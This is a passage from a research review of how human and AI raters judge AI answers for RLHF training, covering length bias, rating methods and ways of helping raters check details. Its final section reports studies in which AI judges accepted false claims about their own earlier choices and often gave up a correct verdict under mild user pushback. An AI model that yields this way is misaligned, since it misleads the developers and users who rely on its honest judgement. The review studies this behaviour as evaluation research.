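To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000.

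The share of choices that went to the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate the contribution of length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few lawyers, and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

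On the same assumptions, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of judgements, and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

The experiment can't establish that the 66% is a bias. A good legal memo covers exceptions and competing arguments, which takes space. When Claude wrote 2,000 words instead of 1,000, it may have added useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to prefer the result. In that case, the improvement attributed to length would have come from content. The new version could also have been padded, which would make length look less important than it was.

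In the original comparisons, the higher-quality answer won 64% of the time in the quarter with the smallest length gaps, 67% and 71% in the next two quarters, and 66% in the quarter with the largest. If every extra page had added value, larger gaps should probably have produced clearer preferences. The lawyers may have used length as a rough sign of thoroughness, or extra material may have stopped being useful after a point. Lengthening answers without adding information would be a cleaner test.

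The eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested also matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89% of the time when comparing and 47% when scoring. Since length nearly always revealed the intended answer, these results don't show that comparison made the judges better at assessing legal reasoning.

### Did experience help?

The lawyers' results also bear on the claim that experts rely more on gist. The most experienced lawyers did worst when comparing, though one might expect them to do best if a quick overall choice lets experts use gist.

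| Years of experience | Comparisons that matched the intended order | Rubric scores that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The least experienced group had only three lawyers and the most experienced had seven, so individual tastes could account for much of the difference. Senior lawyers may also have departed from the intended order because they disagreed with it, perhaps because they were less impressed by length or preferred a memo that reaches its conclusion sooner. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell from these results whether experience made the lawyers' judgement better or worse. But the results don't support the idea that comparison helps mainly by letting experts use knowledge that novices lack.

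### Different questions, different winners

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that scores and comparisons often don't favour the same answers. The researchers recruited 26 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Half of the workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other half compared them in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

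The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie rather than opposite preferences. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its detailed results show that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5.)

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| The scores tie, but the comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
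| The comparison ties, but the scores have a winner | 17.5% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two methods chose opposite answers in only about one pair in seven. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, they disagreed 34% of the time, while guessing would produce 50%. That is still a lot of disagreement, but the 59.4% contradiction rate overstates how often the methods chose opposite answers.

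Some of the mismatch between scores and comparisons is also ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's comparison and the verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule gives 63% agreement between the scores and comparisons in the table. The table combines several workers' judgements on each side, which should reduce the noise, so the choice of method may still have made some difference. But different workers did the scoring and the comparing, so the study can't show how often one person would reverse a preference when asked in another way.

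The abstract's explanation is that people give higher scores to denser answers but prefer accuracy when comparing. The paper's main example shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling that mentioned two people once each. One answer was short and met some of the requirements, while the other was a longer story about sharing an orange that ignored most of them. The workers who compared the two preferred the story, and one called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". Those who scored the answers separately gave the story 2 and the shorter answer 4, because the story broke the rules.

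In this case, scoring drew attention to the requirements, and comparison to which answer was more interesting. Bansal and colleagues don't count how often either pattern occurred, so their study doesn't show that either method generally favours density or accuracy.

The choice of method affected the results of training. The researchers trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, but a developer who tested only with comparisons would have seen a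 large advantage for the comparison-trained model that did not appear under scoring.

Fuzzy-trace theory gives some reason to expect such effects. If people rely on the simplest gist that lets them answer, a question with coarse options should draw on a coarser gist than one that asks for an exact value. Researchers therefore measure gist with coarse options. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, for example, people rated the overall risk of a flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high.

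The implications for rating AI answers are less clear. A score from 1 to 7 is finer than a choice between two answers, so it might make raters look at details, as it seemed to in the peeling example. But a rater can also give 6 to every answer whose gist is "good", whereas a comparison requires some distinction between two good answers. That would produce more ties from scores than from comparisons, and there were more (41% against 31%). A simpler explanation is that about 80% of the scores were above the middle of the scale, which leaves few values to separate the answers. Both explanations fit these results, and Bansal and colleagues didn't vary gist and detail separately.

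### What the rating is for

Whether a preference for length or liveliness counts as an error depends on what the developer wants from the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, and in that role the developer can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about something else, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

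NVIDIA gives its raters a detailed order of priorities, so they seem mostly to be extending NVIDIA's judgement. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT in the same group because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such instructions lead raters to take on different roles, which may partly explain why they often disagree.

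Coyne treats a rating of factual accuracy as evidence of whether the response is accurate. If a shop accepts returns for 14 days, that remains true however many raters prefer a response that says "30 days". The value of their ratings depends on whether they know or check the policy, and agreement among them helps only if it comes from that knowledge.

Tone is different, because there is no correct level of warmth for raters to discover. Coyne still doesn't treat users' preferences as the standard. The developer is entitled to decide how its product should sound, and ratings are useful for applying that decision or learning what customers like. Coyne gives raters authority only on questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, and only when they are a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. People who happen to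 visit Arena or click a thumbs-up button don't meet that condition.

The same distinction applies to the lawyers. Their preference for longer memos could distort the evidence if a developer wants to know whether a memo states the law correctly, but it may be what the developer hoped to learn if it wants memos that lawyers like to receive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no real preference between two answers, and when that happens the developer learns little from a forced choice, whichever aim it has.

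Coyne recommends separating these questions, with different raters, instructions and ways of combining the results for each. A shop could have people who know its policy check the time limits, and have customers rate the tone. An overall comparison mixes the two, so the developer can't tell whether a rater who voted for answer A misunderstood the policy or made a sound judgement of the answer's style.

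However, asking raters separate questions doesn't guarantee that they make separate judgements. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people whose only task was to look for errors still reported fewer of them in authoritative answers. Someone also has to decide how much each judgement should count, a problem that Coyne acknowledges and leaves open. In the toy calculation, this means choosing b, the weight of a correct detail relative to a good impression. Each rater chooses it in an overall comparison, probably without noticing, while whoever assigns the points chooses it in a rubric.

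## Which rating procedures make people check details?

The best-supported way to help raters notice wrong details is to put the relevant source text next to each claim. AI-written critiques also help people find more errors, but they report some that don't exist. Having raters mark errors in the text has led to more accurate models, though it's unclear whether it helps raters notice more. Several other sensible ideas haven't been tested on people who rate text.

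| Procedure | What the rater does | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sources beside claims | Compares each claim with quoted passages | More accurate verdicts on hard claims, until raters had practised |
| AI critiques | Keeps, deletes or adds to a list of suspected errors | More real errors found, and more invented ones |
| Error marking | Highlights each faulty passage and names the fault | A more accurate trained model, but no count of errors noticed |
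| Training with practice | Learns a rule for choosing and practises it with feedback | Choices closer to the rule in a simple game |
| More time | Works under a looser limit | Correlations only |
| Questions on later parts | Answers a question about the end of each answer | None yet |
| Planted errors with feedback | Rates some answers with known errors, then learns which ones they missed | None yet |

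### Sources beside each claim

When the refund policy's "14 days" appears next to answer A's "30 days", a rater only has to compare the two numbers and doesn't need to know or remember either.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The checker runs 50 times per sentence, then takes the most common verdict as final and the share of runs that agree with it as its confidence.

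People recruited through Prolific, who could do research online, judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

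Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of showing people the checker's work. Showing only search results and quotations worked best on sentences where the checker was unsure. This helped people when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence relied on it too much. With quotations alone, overall accuracy rose two points to 91.3%, even though people judged only about one sentence in seven. If they judged the same 280 sentences, their accuracy on those must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

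One possible reason is that a verdict such as "inaccurate" gives raters a gist they can accept without looking at any detail, while a quotation is useful only once they compare it with the claim. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, similarly warns that raters might always defer to an AI assistant that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation.

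As raters improved with practice, quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made people less accurate. Experienced professionals may therefore gain less from such help than newcomers. The accuracy figures also count both false sentences that people rejected and true ones that they accepted, so they don't show how many errors people caught.

Showing raters a source doesn't always make them check details. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed summaries' misrepresentations of news articles even though they could see each article next to its summary. Jain and colleagues' raters saw passages chosen for a single sentence, which are much quicker to check than a whole article.

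Even so, this kind of checking is slow. Without help, people judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking two answers with ten factual sentences each would take 48 minutes, more than three times the 15-minute limit that one of Google's contract raters described.

### One claim at a time

Raters can also judge each claim in an answer separately, so that a correct main point doesn't keep them from noticing a wrong detail. Both refund answers correctly imply "yes" for the customer who bought headphones 10 days ago, but raters can still tell them apart by checking each claim.

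| Claim | What the policy says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: the customer has 30 days | 14 days | Wrong |
| A: the customer can return anything | No opened software | Wrong |
| B: the limit is 14 days | 14 days | Correct |
| B: the shop doesn't accept opened software | No opened software | Correct |

This method is poor at catching omissions. If answer B had said nothing about software, every claim in it would still be correct. To catch the omission, the rater has to look in the answer for each rule in the policy. The list also doesn't show how much a wrong time limit matters to a customer who is well within the correct one.

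Jain and colleagues' checker split sentences into claims the same way in all ten versions, which varied the evidence and verdicts that people saw. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed results for a related method. The study collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and AI misbehaviour. In one condition, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest.

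On one set of factual questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for people to fill in. In another condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason.

| Questions | Kind of help | People's accuracy without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the AI got wrong | Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |
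| All | Suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those the AI got wrong | Suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The overall figures barely moved because people did better on questions the AI got right but much worse on those it got wrong, where checkers are most useful. On the questions it got right, they improved by 11.5 points with the smaller questions and 7.3 with the suggested answers. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, well below chance.

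Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. The AI assistants also couldn't search the web, even for factual questions, so people saw suggestions without sources.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 191 questions where the AI had low confidence. Its results suggest that hints do improve people's judgement when they make it easier to verify the right answer than to keep doubting their first response, for example by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis. A quotation from the refund policy makes checking easier in this way, while a filled-in "yes, 30 days" only makes the answer easier to accept.

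Developers could also ask raters for their own verdict before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on the AI.

### AI-written critiques

A critique is an explanation of what is wrong with particular passages in an answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in computer code.

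To get code with known errors for the test, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

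Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique covered serious problems more fully than reviewers who worked alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. People working this way may be good at rejecting false alarms but still miss whatever the critic misses.

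Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for training. They didn't train a model on the assisted ratings. They assume catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledge that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

Their other test used ChatGPT training data, mostly tasks that didn't involve code. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

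The comparison may overstate how effective critiques are. The 24% is a share of only those answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in half of all answers, for example, the share of all answers would be 12%. A person who reads that an answer has a serious fault may also mark it down too readily. But the test still suggests that a good deal of supposedly flawless training data contained errors that one rater had missed.

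For the refund question, a critic with the policy could highlight "30 days" and quote the correct limit, which a rater could confirm in seconds. Without the policy, a critic might complain that answer B is wrong to exclude opened software because other shops accept it, and a rater who also lacked the policy would have no good way to reject the complaint.

### Marking errors in the text

Error marking makes raters highlight the errors themselves. They have to point to exact words, so an overall impression isn't enough to complete the task, but they can still miss errors.

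In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers received a question, some passages with relevant information, and a model's reply. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and statements that were false or that the passages didn't support. They also reported missing information, marked where it appeared in the passages, and rewrote the reply to fix every fault.

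The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of fault and combined their scores:

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factual accuracy + 0.3 × completeness

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The relevance and accuracy models score small pieces of the reply, so the model in training gets a signal about which sentence was wrong. The weight of 0.5 plays the same role as b in the toy calculation.

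For comparison, the same workers chose between replies in pairs, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on those choices. On 200 test questions, the model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on choices. When workers compared the two models' replies overall, they preferred those from the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and those from the other model in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

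A model trained without the accuracy score made the kind of error the score prevented. It said that raising the cruise ship Costa Concordia had cost about $2 billion, but in the passages that figure was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Because the reply gives a specific figure from a real source, a rater who judged it by general impression would have little reason to object.

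But the experiment doesn't show that marking makes people notice more errors. Wu and colleagues also told the workers who compared replies to consider every error they could find, and nobody planted errors to see which group caught more. The better result could come entirely from the extra information in a marked-up reply, which shows what was wrong and where. Workers did agree more when marking than when comparing, although they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended.

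In Wu and colleagues' study, marking took about four times as long per reply as comparing, though it also produced more information. They report that both tasks took about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker compared four replies or marked only one.

Finer feedback can also fail to help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models for AI-generated images. One learned directly from people's overall ratings of about 5,000 images. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image looked distorted or contained the objects in the prompt, and then combined them. The simpler model predicted people's overall ratings better and would also be cheaper if every extra label cost money.

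However, an AI model labeled the separate qualities, so the study shows little about what people notice. A procedure meant to correct overall impressions also shouldn't be judged by how well it matches overall ratings. Finer feedback did help in an artificial setting where Collins and colleagues knew exactly which qualities mattered.

A finer scale for the overall choice doesn't direct raters' attention to details. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that reward models learn better when raters can choose options such as "slightly better", which counts as 75% of a win. Their method assumes that raters' errors cancel out on average. If most raters overlook a detail such as "30 days", their errors won't cancel out, and a finer scale won't correct them.

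### Making people correct what they flag

Wu and colleagues had workers rewrite every faulty reply, so each error they marked added to their work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of extra work discourages people from reporting errors.

They asked 2,784 Prolific workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, with a claim that a certain figure was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the claims by hand, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things at random:

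- Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they called a claim wrong, and the others only had to call it wrong.
- The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the other seven tables, where four claims were wrong and three were right.

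Workers who had to enter the right value flagged fewer claims and missed more errors. But they flagged fewer correct claims by mistake, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). When Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but these workers still made fewer corrections.

Accuracy didn't fall when people missed more errors, which could happen if they also rejected fewer right claims. With four wrong claims and three right ones, these false alarms would have to fall by roughly five points or more for accuracy to rise by two. Perhaps workers who suspected an error but couldn't find a better value accepted the claim, which would help when the claim was right and hurt when it was wrong.

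Whether to require corrections therefore depends on which mistake is worse. A developer worried about errors getting into training data would want raters to report suspected errors without having to correct them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the claims and another correct those the first group flags.

The chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure. Workers may already have been trying hard, or the bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. Money did little to reduce the Moses illusion either. The first three claims didn't affect later performance, so workers who had just seen the AI make three mistakes in a row were no better at catching the next one.

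The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had taken a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. Raters who like AI may therefore check less strictly than a developer realises.

Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Raters who kept only the gist should have done badly on the digit errors. But these workers checked one number at a time with the table in view, while a rater choosing between two long answers has no particular number to check. The figures also come from very few tables, so the choice of tables may explain some of the differences.

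In the refund example, most raters could probably answer "Does the policy allow 30 days?" if they could see the policy. They might struggle to answer "Does the ban on opened software cover a game with an unused download code?" because they would have to interpret the rule.

### Giving people more time

More time should help raters who know how to check a claim but are too rushed to do it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy on its own. After adjustment for other characteristics, workers who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but raised more false alarms. Slower workers may just be more careful, so this doesn't show what relaxing a time limit would do.

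The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT spent about 50 minutes on each program and still missed many bugs, so time alone isn't always enough. Neither study assigned people different time limits, which makes it hard to say whether a developer should pay for more minutes per answer or for better sources and more raters.

### Teaching raters what to look for

Rater training has worked in at least one experiment, but with a video game instead of text. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short routes driven by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. People could choose between routes by adding up the points earned so far, or by considering how far each route departs from the best possible play. These two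 rules can favor different routes.

The researchers taught people one of the two rules using a worked example and practice with feedback. With ten people per group, those taught either rule followed it more closely than people without that training. Following a rule didn't always produce a better reward model, though. Choices based on adding up points led to comparatively poor results in training.

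The training only partly carried over to a second game, with a spaceship and a new scoring system. People who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but those taught the harder rule followed it no more closely than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the harder rule tired people out. Untrained people also already followed that rule fairly well, so there was less room for improvement.

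Two lighter methods had some effect in the first game. Displaying each route's score changed people's choices even though nobody told them to use it. Rewording the question worked for some rules in some settings. For text, easy equivalents to try might be displaying the policy's time limit beside both answers, or asking "Which answer states the policy correctly?" instead of "Which answer is better?".

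A comparable training course for text might teach raters to check every number and exception before considering tone. The game results suggest keeping the rule simple, especially if raters move between subjects. But people playing the game could see everything they needed to calculate the score, whereas raters taught to look for wrong time limits would still need to know the correct ones.

### Planted errors and reading questions

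A developer could test whether such training works by mixing answers with known mistakes into the ordinary work, then tell raters which mistakes they missed. Beck and colleagues propose placing manipulated items throughout a task to see whether people detect them, and perhaps adapting the task to the results. OpenAI's contractors have made such items, but McAleese and colleagues used them to train and test critics, not to give raters feedback.

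Planted errors would also give a direct estimate of how often raters miss mistakes, but the estimate for one person would be rough. If a rater catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. With one planted error in every 20 comparisons, a rater would need to complete 400 comparisons to see those 20 errors. The method would work better for measuring a whole team, or for identifying someone who misses almost everything.

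Errors planted to test raters would have to resemble the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were, on average, harder to spot and more severe than the natural bugs raters had already caught. Raters who expect planted errors may reject correct claims, so some test items should contain no error.

De Langis and colleagues, who found that raters often skip the later parts of answers, suggest asking comprehension questions about those parts but didn't test the idea. In the refund example, where answer B mentions opened software last, a rater who stopped early would have to go back to answer a question such as "According to answer B, can the customer return opened software?"

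Asking raters about a detail in an answer would ensure only that they had found it. A rater could correctly report that answer A allows 30 days without knowing or caring that the policy allows 14. Raters who learn that the questions always concern the last paragraph may also start skipping the middle. Asking them to compare the detail with the policy would be more useful, but that is a form of claim checking and has the same drawbacks.

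Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped answers, recommends that raters state their criteria before choosing. A rater who writes "I'll check the time limit first" can't quietly decide afterwards that warmth mattered more. This too is only a proposal, and a rater can name accuracy as the main criterion and still miss the error.

### AI judges instead of people

AI judges don't get tired and can read every word of both answers, so Wu tested whether they would be harder to mislead about their own choices than the people in the swap experiment. Fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected, and asked what made that answer stronger.

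Nine of the models almost always objected to the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original choice disagreed with the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

People failed to object to 91% of swaps, but their test wasn't equivalent to the models'. People saw only one answer and had to rely on memory, while the models still had both answers and their own earlier explanation in the conversation, so they could check the false statement against what they had written.

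To see how much the explanations mattered, Wu reran the test with models that had given only a choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected, so some apparently worked out or looked up their choice without the explanation.

Mild disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models tested this way, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that can report its choice correctly may still abandon it when a user or developer expresses an opinion. Developers can avoid this problem by not telling the judge what they think.

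None of this measures whether AI judges detect wrong details. Jain and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found that an AI checker with web search was more accurate than the majority vote of people with web search. For routine facts, replacing human checkers with such a system could improve accuracy and save money. An AI judge that can't look anything up may rely on the style and citation cues that misled judges in earlier tests.

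People and AI systems also make different mistakes, so combining them could do better than either alone. On 12.7% of the questions in Shi and colleagues' data, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The methods Shi and colleagues tried, most of which were based on how confident each side was, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. Jain and colleagues did gain from sending people the sentences their checker was unsure about, because its confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong.
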